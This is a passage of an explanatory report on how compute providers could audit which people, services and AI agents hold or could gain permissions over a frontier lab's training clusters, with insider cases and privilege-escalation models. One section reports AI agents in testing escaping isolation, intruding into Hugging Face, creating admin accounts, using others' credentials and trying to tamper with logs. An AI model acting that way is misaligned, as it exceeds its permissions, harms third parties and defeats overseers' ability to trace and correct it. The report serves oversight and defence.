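# How compute providers can audit who holds access to a frontier AI lab's training infrastructure

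## Who has access to a training cluster, and why a provider might check

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops some of the most advanced AI models. It trains them on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips, connected by fast networks so that they can work on a single calculation. Some labs own their clusters. Others rent some or all of the capacity from a compute provider, which may be a general cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, or a specialist in AI computing such as CoreWeave. When a lab rents, its staff, programs and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software) use the provider's machines.

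An outside auditor and a regulator may also be involved. The auditor, who belongs to neither company, examines such an arrangement and reports on it. The regulator is a public body that could require an examination or act on the result. Neither has a settled role in deciding who may use a training cluster. For the most part, the lab grants permissions and keeps the list of who holds them.

### What the cluster holds

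The chips are the easiest asset to value, because the provider bills for their time. The lab's training code runs on these chips. It feeds data to the model, spreads the calculation over the machines and restarts it when hardware fails. Attached storage holds the training data, which has often been through long and expensive cleaning.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and fairly ordinary software can run the model without the lab's help. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which is a large download but easy to store. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints at intervals so that a run can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint contains the weights at that moment, usually with extra numbers for continuing the training. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief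 as the finished model. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for protecting weights, based on how capable an attacker the defences should stop.

Different systems usually control access to these assets. An engineer may be able to start jobs on ten thousand chips without being able to read the finished weights, or the reverse. The phrase "access to the cluster" is therefore too imprecise for an audit.

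### Identities and permissions

Authentication verifies who is making a request. An engineer signs in with a password and a hardware key, and the lab's identity provider (its sign-in system) issues a token, a short signed message that other systems accept as proof of her identity. Authorisation is a separate check of what she may do. Even after she signs in, the system may block her from deleting another team's checkpoint.

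A principal is anything that can hold permissions, such as a person, a program or a group. If an administrator lets a data team read a storage folder, the team is the principal, and every member can read the folder, including people who join later. A role is a named set of permissions that principals take on when they need it. For example, the person on call for the cluster takes on a role that allows restarting failed jobs, and gives it up when the shift ends.

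Programs need identities too. A training job that runs for two months has to write checkpoints when nobody is signed in, so it acts under its own account, called a service identity. The job's standing permission to write to the checkpoint folder is an entitlement, meaning a principal's permission to perform a particular action on a particular resource. A principal authenticates by presenting a credential, such as a password, key or token. Anyone with a copy of the credential can act as that principal, and the records will generally look the same no matter who used it.

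A researcher without permission to read the model weights may still be able to start a job whose service identity can read them, so a list of staff with logins is a poor guide to who has access.

### Reasons to check

Insiders have already stolen material about AI infrastructure. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. HK01's *前Google工程師「盜取AI商業機密」回中國創業被判監 成美國首例*, a Hong Kong news report on his sentencing, says he moved more than 500 confidential files to a private cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's own chips, its GPU systems and the networking that lets thousands of chips work as one machine, and Ding wanted them for a start-up in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him on fourteen counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage but upheld the seven of trade-secret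 theft. HK01 reports a sentence of twelve months less a day.

While Ding was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office so that he would seem to be at work. The door system authenticated the badge but not the person carrying it. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were weakly protected because a large number of Google employees could open them, according to 世界新聞網's *美首宗AI經濟間諜案 Google工程師竊密外洩中國 最重恐關175年*, a report in a Chinese-language American newspaper. An auditor would treat such broad access as a finding about entitlements. Ding's job seems to have given him the right to read what he took, so a review of permissions would not have flagged him, though it might have shown that too many people had access.

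Sabotage requires a different kind of permission, one to change or stop other people's work. In October 2024 TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and demanded a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The newspaper Legal Weekly cited an internal memo accusing Tian of sabotaging his team's training tasks through code manipulation and unauthorised modifications. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* repeats the accusation and includes ByteDance's statement that rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses in the millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated".

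The outcome became public only in October 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a ruling it had seen. *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), a summary of that report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states that the court ordered Tian to forfeit his wages and pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. Tian's account is much narrower than the memo's. He told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and he conceded that this was wrong.

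The difference matters for an audit because the two accounts of what Tian did involve different permissions. He would have needed a permission in the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, to stop a colleague's job, and write access to a code repository or a shared folder to alter the code that the job was going to run. It is unclear from the press reports which he used. A provider able to inspect only the scheduler could have examined the first possibility but not the second.

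A provider might also look for training runs that the lab's leadership did not approve. The nearest documented case is small and ended in the destruction of data. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper's summary of an account by China's top prosecutors, describes an engineer surnamed Wang at a Beijing technology company. In July and August 2024, the company told his department three times to move its data to another cluster, and announced that the department would then lose its right to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the message. On 3 September he signed in to the old cluster with his old account and password, which still worked.

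He then issued a command, with the highest administrator rights, to delete every file in another department's directory, and went home. The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed. By then it had erased 89 terabytes, including training data and models the company had built itself. Prosecutors found that Wang had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power to run his own models and had wanted to clear storage space for them. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

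Two access-control errors made this possible. The company had withdrawn the department's permission in a group chat but hadn't changed Wang's account, and the account could delete files unrelated to his job. Comparing the access people should have with the access their accounts give them would reveal either error. The unapproved run itself is harder to catch this way, because a job started from a valid account looks much like any other. A full frontier training run would be difficult to hide from a lab's own managers, since it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. The more realistic worry is probably fine-tuning, a short further training of a finished model, which needs far fewer chips and can remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

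In all of these cases the lab is the victim. It has good reason to want an accurate list of who has access, and a provider that offered to help compile one would be selling a security service. Another reason to check is that the people who run the lab could misuse their own access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) observes that anyone who seizes power has so far needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would weaken that check. One route the paper describes is exclusive access, in which a few people inside a lab or a government can use highly capable models that nobody else has, perhaps before outsiders know what the models can do. The chips that trained a model can later run a very large number of copies of it, so a small group that controlled the cluster would have a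 large workforce.

This is a forecast that isn't based on any past case. It assumes that AI systems can stand in for skilled people in fields such as hacking and military planning, and that rivals will lack anything comparable for long enough to matter. Control of the training cluster is also only part of the danger, since a group that had copied the weights could run the model on other machines. But if the worry is that a handful of executives have too much access, an audit has to work without trusting them. An auditor who relies on the lab's own list of who has access is relying on an organisation those executives direct.

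AI agents pose a distinct problem because it can be hard to tell afterwards that an agent was the actor. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents were involved and that some of their efforts to cheat on the tests included trying to tamper with logs (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

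According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet had grounds to link this to the intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and the match suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI therefore connected the intrusion with its own testing a week after the intrusion ended, and about a day after the 19 July alert. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had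 led responders to the same family of tests, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped.

Attribution here depended on credentials, which were poorly suited to it. OpenAI writes that, by design, many research workloads shared a credential for one internal service. A log entry under a shared credential could come from anything that holds it, which may be hundreds of jobs. At Hugging Face, the agents had used real users' credentials, so the account names in the records would at first have pointed to people who had done nothing. On 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves, none of which would have appeared on an accurate list of principals from that spring.

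It is unclear how much of the delay came from the shared credential. OpenAI also acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another when it was first discovered. Still, some of the affected systems ran in a public cloud, so another company presumably held part of the record of which identity did what.

The outside investigators had only the access that OpenAI gave them. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to METR's text, which beSpacific reposted in August 2026. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI had defined that period as the scope of the incident. The Decoder reported that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most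 serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

### The question

Can a compute provider establish which of a lab's people, internal services and AI agents hold, or could indirectly acquire, permissions over the infrastructure the lab trains on? How much of the answer could be established without trusting anything the lab says?

Searches up to October 2026 found no complete published scheme for a compute provider to audit who has access to a lab's training infrastructure, but existing work covers parts of the problem. Cloud security researchers have methods for working out what a given set of permissions allows. Proposals for auditing AI companies discuss what an outsider should be able to see, and research on verifying compute use addresses how to confirm what a set of chips has been doing. Ordinary auditors have long experience testing whether a client's list is complete. Each of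 these has evidence or practice behind it, but combining them into an access audit by a compute provider is inference, and depends first on which of the lab's systems the provider can observe from its own side.

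## What the provider can see at each layer

A request to read a checkpoint or stop a job passes through several systems, called authorisation layers, that each decide separately whether to allow it. At each layer, an auditor needs to know who writes the rules, who enforces them, who keeps the log, and whether the provider can read the rules or the log. The answers depend mostly on how much of the cluster the lab runs itself.

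### Three ways of renting

Lambda, an American company that rents out AI clusters, offers the same dedicated hardware in three forms. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) sets out who controls what in each. A customer that rents bare machines gets root access (unrestricted administrator rights) on every machine, and Lambda keeps no permanent login. The customer manages the user accounts, keys and logs, and can give a Lambda engineer temporary access when something needs fixing.

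On a jointly managed cluster, Lambda keeps narrow access for routine operations, and the customer can revoke that access at any time. Lambda provides an audit trail of its own actions, not the customer's.

On a fully managed cluster, Lambda runs Kubernetes for the customer. Kubernetes is open-source software that places programs on the machines of a cluster and restarts them when they fail. Only Lambda can administer the machines. The customer's staff sign in to Kubernetes through their own identity provider, and their roles determine what they can do there.

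The more control a lab has over its cluster, the less its provider can audit. A lab that worries about theft of its weights has a good reason to rent bare-metal servers, because fewer outsiders can reach them. If it also wanted the provider to check who has access, it would have to give up some of that protection or make an exception for the provider.

Other companies divide responsibility for a managed cluster similarly. CoreWeave manages the hardware, the operating system image and the Kubernetes control plane (the software that creates and changes jobs and permissions), while the customer manages whatever it runs on top. Google Cloud's *GKE shared responsibility* says that, for its Kubernetes service, Google operates the server that receives requests, the components that authenticate and authorise them, and the audit-logging configuration. Crusoe, another AI specialist, publishes a *Shared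 Responsibility Model* that makes Crusoe responsible for the infrastructure and control plane and the customer responsible for its workloads, and the two share responsibility for the layers in between.

A company that administers a machine can usually read what is on it, whatever its contract allows. CoreWeave states that it accesses customer data only as needed for critical operations. Below, "can read" means the provider has the record in the normal course of its service. The provider would probably still need the lab's agreement to use that record for an audit.

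### From the machines to the job scheduler

The provider controls the building. Lambda, for example, keeps door logs for at least a year and camera recordings for at least 90 days. Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or change its settings even when the main system is off. These controllers are on a management network with its own firewall. Anyone who can sign in to one may be able to bypass every layer above it, so an audit has to count these logins as permissions. Lambda ships its machines with secure controller passwords but does not specify who holds them after it hands over a bare cluster, so an auditor would have to ask.

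A provider has the fullest view of the cloud account layer, where the lab orders machines, creates storage and adds users. Lab administrators write the access policies, and the provider enforces them and logs their use. The logs that CoreWeave can forward to customers include API requests and actions in its web console.

But these policies cover only part of the cluster. CoreWeave's *Identity and access management (IAM)* lists three areas with separate authorisation: data in object storage, permissions inside Kubernetes clusters, and access to clusters that run the company's version of Slurm, a widely used job scheduler. A provider that exported only the account policies would miss most of the permissions that matter in training. It could also mistake the ability to sign in for permission to act. According to CoreWeave, every user in a customer's organisation can by default authenticate to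 all of the organisation's Kubernetes clusters, and roles then limit what each user can do.

Kubernetes handles requests through a program called the API server. Lab administrators write rules that tie a user or group to a role, and the API server applies them. On a managed cluster the provider runs this server, so it has both the rules and the server's audit log. CoreWeave's *Support Access Management* describes the Kubernetes audit log as covering user actions, changes to resources and authentication details for all requests to the cluster's API. This log is probably the best single record a provider has of what a lab's users do.

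The Kubernetes audit log has gaps. CoreWeave does not commit to keeping these logs so that it can supply them later, so an auditor who arrives months after an event may find nothing. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, the customer turns on the audit log, as Tigera's *Kubernetes audit logs* shows, so a lab can decide whether the record exists. The log also doesn't record an engineer signing in directly to a machine and copying a file there, because this does not go through the API server.

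The job scheduler usually has its own list of users. In CoreWeave's version of Slurm, this list can come from the lab's identity provider. CoreWeave's *SUNK User Provisioning* describes how software copies the lab's users and groups into CoreWeave's account system, then uses them to create Linux and Slurm users on the cluster.

Amazon leaves more of this to the customer. On HyperPod, its service for training clusters, the customer creates a Linux user on every machine, registers it with Slurm, and then has to map each user to an identity in the cloud account. Until the mapping is done, every session starts under the same generic account, ssm-user, according to AWS's *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access*. Records on the machines would then show one name for everybody, much as OpenAI's shared credential did in July 2026. The cloud account's record of who opened each session would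 presumably be the only way to tell users apart.

A lab can also install its own scheduler, which may add a detailed set of access controls. One example is NVIDIA's Run:ai, which divides a cluster's chips among teams. NVIDIA's *Permissions* lists about forty kinds of object that users can be allowed to view, create, edit or delete. Administrators combine these permissions into roles, and an access rule assigns a role to a user, group or service account within a scope such as a project or department. Run:ai also has its own sign-in settings and an audit log of changes to clusters, projects and other objects. Only administrators with rights across the whole Run:ai account can read that log.

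Some permissions in NVIDIA's list, including the one for access keys, do not appear on the screen where administrators review roles, so screenshots of that screen would give an auditor incomplete evidence. The permission set for managing training jobs also gives access to "all related data and resources required for their management", which someone reading only the role's name might not realise.

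NVIDIA's *Cluster Authentication* says that Run:ai's predefined roles map onto Kubernetes roles, so giving someone a role in Run:ai can also give them permissions in Kubernetes. If the lab has installed Run:ai on a managed cluster, the provider could probably see the resulting activity in Kubernetes. It would not have Run:ai's access rules, and when someone acts through Run:ai's interface, it might see only Run:ai's service identity rather than the person's.

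### Federation and the lab's identity provider

Labs rarely keep a separate password for every system. With federation, the provider's systems accept sign-in tokens from the lab's identity provider. CoreWeave's *Implement unmanaged authentication* gives the steps for a Kubernetes cluster:

1. The lab registers the cluster as an application with its identity provider, which might be Okta, Google or Microsoft Entra.
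2. The lab configures the cluster to trust that identity provider, and chooses which field of the sign-in token the cluster will treat as the username. CoreWeave's example uses the email address. The lab can choose another field for group names.
3. A lab administrator writes a Kubernetes rule that gives a role to the username or group. Until then, the user can authenticate but has no permissions.
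4. An engineer signs in with the identity provider, which returns a signed token.
5. The cluster checks the token, reads the username and groups from it, and applies the rules that match.

When someone signs in through the lab's identity provider, the compute provider's log records an address such as alice@example.com. The compute provider knows that the lab's identity provider signed a token containing that address, but it has not checked that Alice exists or that she was the one typing. A stolen or forged token would pass the same test. Oracle's *Authenticating Cluster Users using an External OpenID Connect (OIDC) Identity Provider* states that customers of Oracle's cloud are responsible for setting up and maintaining their users' authentication details.

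Cloud accounts often use a variant in which a person or program exchanges the token for temporary credentials that belong to a role. The log then typically shows the role and a short session label that the lab supplies, which may be an email address or just a job name such as "training-job-7". marimo's *Workload Identity Federation*, written for a data-science notebook product, gives an example in which the token identifies a project. The cloud grants access to the project, and the software passes the temporary credentials to the notebook, so presumably anyone who can run code in that project can use them.

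Groups create a more serious gap. If a Kubernetes rule gives administrator rights to a group called "platform-admins", the provider sees the rule but not who is in the group or how many members it has. It learns names only as people sign in, so it has no record of an engineer who joined the group last year and has never used the cluster. An audit of standing permissions is supposed to find her, because she could delete a checkpoint at any time.

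Copying users and groups into the provider's account system, as CoreWeave offers to do, narrows this gap. The provider then has a membership list that includes people who have never signed in. If it kept old versions, it could also see when names appeared and disappeared. But the lab still supplies the list, and the provider cannot tell from it whether an entry belongs to an employee, several people sharing an account, or an AI agent.

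Service identities can be easier to see than people. Kubernetes creates some of them itself, so on a managed cluster the provider's server has the list. CoreWeave recommends these Kubernetes accounts for automated work, and its example creates a token that lasts a year (8,760 hours). The provider can establish, without asking the lab, that the account exists and what Kubernetes lets it do, but it can't establish who has a copy of the token.

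None of these schemes has a separate category for AI agents. CoreWeave's account policies apply to users and groups, and Run:ai's access rules apply to users, groups and service accounts. An agent therefore acts under one of these types of identity, and a provider could tell that it was an agent only if the lab had given it a separate account and labelled that account honestly.

The compute provider may also run the lab's identity provider. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, describes research systems built on Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, with identity based on Microsoft's Entra ID. Microsoft ran both the cloud and the sign-in service, so it presumably stored sign-in records that a provider running only the cloud would not have had. OpenAI's administrators would still have decided who belonged in the directory. OpenAI has since announced that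 it is raising the security standards for its research environments, so these details may have changed.

The provider can see less of what happens in a lab's in-house tools. *Fortifying the Foundations*, a secondhand summary of OpenAI's 2024 description, mentions a tool called AccessManager that requires several people to approve a request and grants access for a limited time. A provider might see a new grant appear in the cloud account and disappear a few hours later. Without the tool's own records, the provider would not know whether anyone had approved the grant, or who.

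### The stores for weights and data

Checkpoints and training data usually sit in object storage, which holds files in containers called buckets, or in a file system that all the machines share. CoreWeave's *IAM Access Policies* describes two kinds of policy for object storage. Account policies decide who can create buckets and manage access keys. Other policies, which apply to the organisation or to a single bucket, decide who can upload, download and delete files. The lab writes both kinds and CoreWeave enforces them, so CoreWeave can read the rules for who may download a checkpoint. If those rules refer to groups, CoreWeave again needs the membership list.

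A shared file system is harder to audit from outside because ordinary Linux file permissions usually control who can open each folder. Lab staff can change those permissions from within the cluster at any time, and the provider normally sees only the volume and its size.

Encryption by the provider doesn't change this much. Lambda encrypts each cluster's storage with a key generated when it builds the cluster. This protects the data if someone pulls a drive out of the rack, but it doesn't stop a user who has signed in. A lab could restrict access to its checkpoints further by encrypting them again with its own keys, but the provider couldn't see who was able to use those keys either.

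### The layers compared

The table shows what a provider can read about the lab's permissions under each arrangement. It adds CoreWeave's and Google's practices on managed clusters to Lambda's three-way division. The entries for the cloud account and storage on bare and jointly managed machines are inferences. Individual contracts will differ.

| Layer | Bare machines | Jointly managed cluster | Fully managed cluster |
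|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and management network | Provider reads door and camera records. Lab has administrator rights on the machines. | Provider also reads what its revocable access covers. | Provider administers the machines and reads their system records. |
| Cloud account | Provider reads users, policies and log, which cover little beyond ordering and support. | As for bare machines. | Provider reads users, policies and log, which cover clusters and storage administration. |
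| Cluster manager | Lab writes and enforces the rules and keeps the log. Provider reads nothing. | Lab writes the rules. Provider reads them only with the lab's agreement. | Lab writes the rules. Provider enforces them and can read rules and log. |
| Job scheduler | Lab runs it. Provider reads nothing. | Provider reads it only with the lab's agreement. | Provider can read the user list of a scheduler it supplies, but not the rules of one the lab installed. |
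| Identity provider and in-house tools | Provider reads nothing. | Provider reads nothing. | Provider reads users and groups that the lab copies across, and names in tokens. |
| Stores for weights and data | Lab sets and enforces permissions. Provider reads nothing. | Provider reads permissions only with the lab's agreement. | Provider reads the policies of object storage it runs, but not file permissions or the lab's own keys. |

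To audit access to a bare cluster, the provider has to ask the lab for almost all the information. A fully managed cluster gives the provider more to start from, because the provider already enforces many of the access rules. Even then, it needs the lab to match usernames to people.

### Checks that answer other questions

Several existing checks on compute customers sound similar to an access audit but establish something else.

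Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their clients are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require the same of companies that sell AI computing. Above a threshold of total computation, providers would verify the client, keep records, and report clients that matched a high-risk profile. These checks could reveal that a customer was a front for a sanctioned company, but not which of a legitimate lab's employees can read the weights.

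Egan and Heim briefly consider an AI model that tries to acquire computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies. They want providers to ensure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That might stop an agent from opening an account under a false name, but an agent that misuses its own lab's account would pass, because the lab is who it claims to be. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 intrusion began inside a lab that would have passed any such check.

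Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, focus more on what customers do. In compute accounting, the provider estimates how many calculations a customer has run from the type of chips and the hours of use. In workload classification, it identifies the kind of job being run. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips fairly evenly busy and produces distinctive traffic between machines but little to the internet. Researchers using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that most such tests used jobs the researchers had generated themselves, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

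Both methods rely on how the machines behave, so they don't require a list of users. A provider could conclude that a customer had trained a very large model in March without knowing who started the run or who else had access to start it.

Heim and colleagues describe the data that compute providers already hold, drawing on six companies' privacy policies and on interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Billing records list the hardware a customer requested and the number of hours the customer used it. Providers record power consumption and network traffic for the whole cluster, and some also measure how busy the chips in individual machines are. Providers typically can't retain or inspect the customer's code and data.

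Some of the data concerns people inside the customer, including legal names, user names, email addresses, and information about customer organisations and the people in them. Providers also record the places, devices and internet addresses from which users connect. Heim and colleagues discuss using this data to verify who the customer is, but warn that a customer could falsify much of it. Their list doesn't include roles, group membership or permissions. They assign access control to the customer, and note that linking cloud accounts reliably to individuals still needs work. CoreWeave's documentation suggests that the provider of a managed cluster now holds much more data than they list, because it runs the system that applies the permissions.

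Another closely related practice is reviewing access by the provider's own staff. CoreWeave offers customers an optional system in which its employees must request access to a cluster or server. The customer has two hours to approve or refuse, and approved access ends after eight hours. On physical servers, CoreWeave staff typically sign in with an account that can run commands as an administrator, and CoreWeave keeps records of those commands for twelve months.

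An access audit should include these employees because they have considerable powers, but an audit limited to them leaves out everyone at the lab. So does a SOC 2 report, a common independent report on a service company's controls. Lambda has completed SOC 2, and it lists managing the customer's users, from sign-in to the removal of old accounts, among the customer's typical responsibilities.

### Labs that own their clusters

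When a lab owns its cluster, the compute provider and the customer are the same company. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own AI products. Such a company could see every layer in the table because its own staff run them. It could produce a far more complete list of permissions than any outside provider, but no independent party would vouch for it.

Egan and Heim suggest that large companies might have to monitor and record their internal use of AI computing as if they were their own customers. Heim and colleagues add that a lab and provider owned by the same company have an incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower protection, rules that separate the two businesses, and possibly direct inspection by a regulator. They extend the concern to close partnerships, such as those between OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, where the provider has a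 financial interest in the lab's progress.

None of those measures was designed to check permissions. Inspecting permissions would require giving an outsider direct access to the company's identity provider, cluster managers and storage rules, because no other company holds a copy. Many labs own some clusters and lease others. A provider could then audit only the clusters it leases out, even if the credentials for them are stored on a machine in the lab's own building.

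## Granted, effective and reachable permissions

The provider has to define "having access" even on a fully managed cluster, where it can read many of the rules. Suppose a lab keeps its checkpoints in one storage folder and wants to know who can delete them. The folder's policy gives that right only to a group called "storage-admins", which has five members, all engineers. A help-desk employee isn't a member, but she can add people to any group, including herself. One of the five engineers has deleted a checkpoint in the past 90 days, according to the log.

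A granted permission is one that a policy gives directly to a named principal, which here is only the group. An effective permission is one that a principal has now, counting groups, roles and inheritance, so five engineers have it. A reachable permission is one that a principal could obtain by using the permissions it already has, so adding the help-desk employee brings the total to six people. An exercised permission is one that a principal has used, according to the records, and only one engineer has done so.

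All four answers are correct. Someone investigating a past deletion would start with the exercised permissions. Finding out who could delete the next checkpoint requires the reachable permissions, which usually take the most work to determine because the lab's systems don't store them as a list.

Effective permissions can change even if the customer edits nothing, because customers often rely on ready-made policies that the cloud company writes and updates. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how Amazon updated one of these policies in December 2021 and accidentally let its support service read customers' stored files, when it meant to let the service see only descriptions of their data. An auditor who had recorded only the policy's name in November and found the same name in January would have missed the change, because she would have needed a dated copy of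 the text to detect it.

Chains of groups and roles also hide powerful users. An undated article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives an example from the security company Sonrai. An employee belongs to a group that lets him take on a role, and that role lets him take on another, which makes him an administrator in a separate part of the company's cloud. In one company, almost half of the administrators had inherited that status. This is a seller's account of a single customer, so it shows that the problem can be large but not how common it is.

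### How much access goes unused

Measurements of ordinary cloud accounts show a wide gap between the permissions granted and those used, but most of these measurements come from companies that sell a remedy. Sonrai analysed 25 large enterprises with more than 10,000 cloud accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024). The average enterprise had 11,290 identities, 81% of which belonged to machines. Of the identities with sensitive permissions, 92% had not used them for more than 90 days.

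Sonrai Security's software removes unused permissions, so the company benefits from a high number. Its later marketing also overstates the result. The title of its post *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* refers to permissions, but the study counted identities. The post also applies the 92% to all 11,000 identities at a typical company to get 10,120 with unused privileges, although the study's percentage covers only identities that had sensitive permissions.

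Newer data suggest a smaller but still considerable gap. Tenable (2026), another security company, used records collected from cloud and company systems between April and October 2025. It found that 49% of the identities with the most serious excess permissions were dormant, according to the Indian technology magazine Voice&Data. In contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) claims that 99% of more than 680,000 cloud identities had excessive permissions. The company published the same count in 2022, so the data are probably at least four years old. An identity also counts towards the 99% even if it uses most of its permissions, so the high figure is less surprising.

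The most relevant figure for a compute provider may come from Microsoft, because it runs a cloud itself. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) covers 209 million identities that one of its products found in customers' clouds during 2023. Only 2% of the 51,000 permissions granted to these identities were used. The 51,000 is presumably a count of different kinds of permission, since it is far smaller than the number of identities. Microsoft was promoting the product, but it had still compared granted permissions with their use for a very large number of customer identities.

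University researchers Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source applications written for Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand, and worked out from the code which permissions each one needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed. The averages are much further apart, at 683 granted and 2.4 needed, because some developers use a wildcard, a symbol that grants every action in a service at once. The applications came from public code repositories, so the results may not apply to a large company's private accounts.

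None of these samples is a training cluster. An unused permission may still be necessary. An engineer who can restore a damaged checkpoint may go years without doing it, and her permission would look unnecessary in 90 days of records. The permissions someone has used are also weak evidence of what they would do under new instructions.

AI agents make unused permissions riskier, according to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), a joint study with the access-control company Oso of 2.4 million workers' accounts in business software. Cyera, which sells data security, argues that people don't use most of their access because they are slow and follow routines. An agent that inherits an employee's permissions could try all of them.

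The argument in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) is plausible, but its headline number, that workers use 4% of all granted permissions, is unreliable. Cyera says that only 4% of workers do anything in most applications over 90 days, and that those workers use 17% of their permissions. If workers hold similar numbers of permissions, Cyera's figures imply that they use less than 1% of the total.

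Unused permissions matter most when they can lead to others. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8% of the applications they studied had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain more. An auditor has to trace such permissions from one principal to the next to find out what access they could give.

### The permission-flow model

In the 2026 version of *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid give a precise model of how permissions can pass between entities in Amazon's cloud. An entity is a user, group, role or service. A flow runs from one entity to another if the second can receive the first's permissions. For example, a flow runs from a group to each person who could join it, and is on only if that person is a member.

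The model first works out what everyone has now. Write A(y) for the set of permissions that entity y has. If the flows from x₁, x₂ and so on into y are on, the new set is:

A′(y) = A(y) ∪ A(x₁) ∪ A(x₂) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means "combined with". Each entity keeps its own permissions and adds those of every entity with an open flow into it. The program applies this rule to all the entities in repeated rounds, because a permission that reaches a group in one round may reach the group's members in the next. It stops when a round changes nothing. The result is the list of effective permissions.

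Some permissions also let their holder turn on flows that are off. For example, the help-desk employee can use her right to edit groups to turn on the flow from storage-admins to herself. Hu and Khurshid define privilege escalation as a sequence of such moves. It starts with a principal that the attacker controls and a target permission that this principal lacks. At each step, the principal uses a permission it has by then to turn on a flow, and the program reapplies the union rule. The sequence is an escalation path if the principal ends up with the target permission, as the help-desk employee does in one step.

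To find out which permissions can open flows, they reviewed the documentation for more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud and grouped the relevant ones into 219 templates. Each template gives a source type, a receiver type, and the operations that can open a flow between them. The templates fall into five categories. In the table below, the examples from a training cluster are invented.

| Category | How the permission spreads | Possible example on a training cluster | Templates |
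|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | A principal asks the access-control system to give an entity more permissions, and is allowed to ask. | An engineer who can edit policies gives her own account the right to delete checkpoints. | 15 |
| Permission delegation | A principal gets another service to change an entity's permissions on its behalf. | An engineer tells a deployment tool to restart a service under a more powerful role. | 149 |
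| Permission inheritance | A principal links an entity to another that already has the permission. | The help-desk employee adds herself to storage-admins. | 6 |
| Code execution | A principal runs code under another entity's identity. | A researcher submits a job that runs under a service identity. | 42 |
| Credential takeover | A principal creates or resets another entity's credential and signs in as that entity. | A support engineer issues himself a new key for a service identity. | 7 |

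The number of templates in a category doesn't show how dangerous it is. Resetting someone's password is one of the simplest attacks, but its category has only seven templates. Delegation has 149, and people reading policies are especially likely to overlook it because permission to update a deployment doesn't look like permission to change who has access.

The templates cover only Amazon's operations. Hu and Khurshid say the same method would work for Kubernetes and other clouds if someone wrote templates for them. An audit of a training cluster would need those templates, as well as templates for the lab's scheduler, such as Slurm, and for the connections between systems. The connections may take the most work, because they include rules like Run:ai's, which give someone with a role in one system a role in another.

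Some harms also depend on a combination of permissions. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024), which presents a similar model, describes a user who can overwrite files in a storage bucket and can also take on a role that creates encryption keys. He could replace the company's files with copies encrypted under a key he controls, then demand a ransom. An auditor who checked only who can create keys, or only who can overwrite files, could easily misjudge the risk he poses.

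### Four hundred researchers and one access list

Suppose 400 researchers at a lab can submit training jobs, which run under a service identity, J. J can take on a role, C, which can write to the checkpoint folder. The folder's access list contains only C.

A researcher can reach the folder in two moves:

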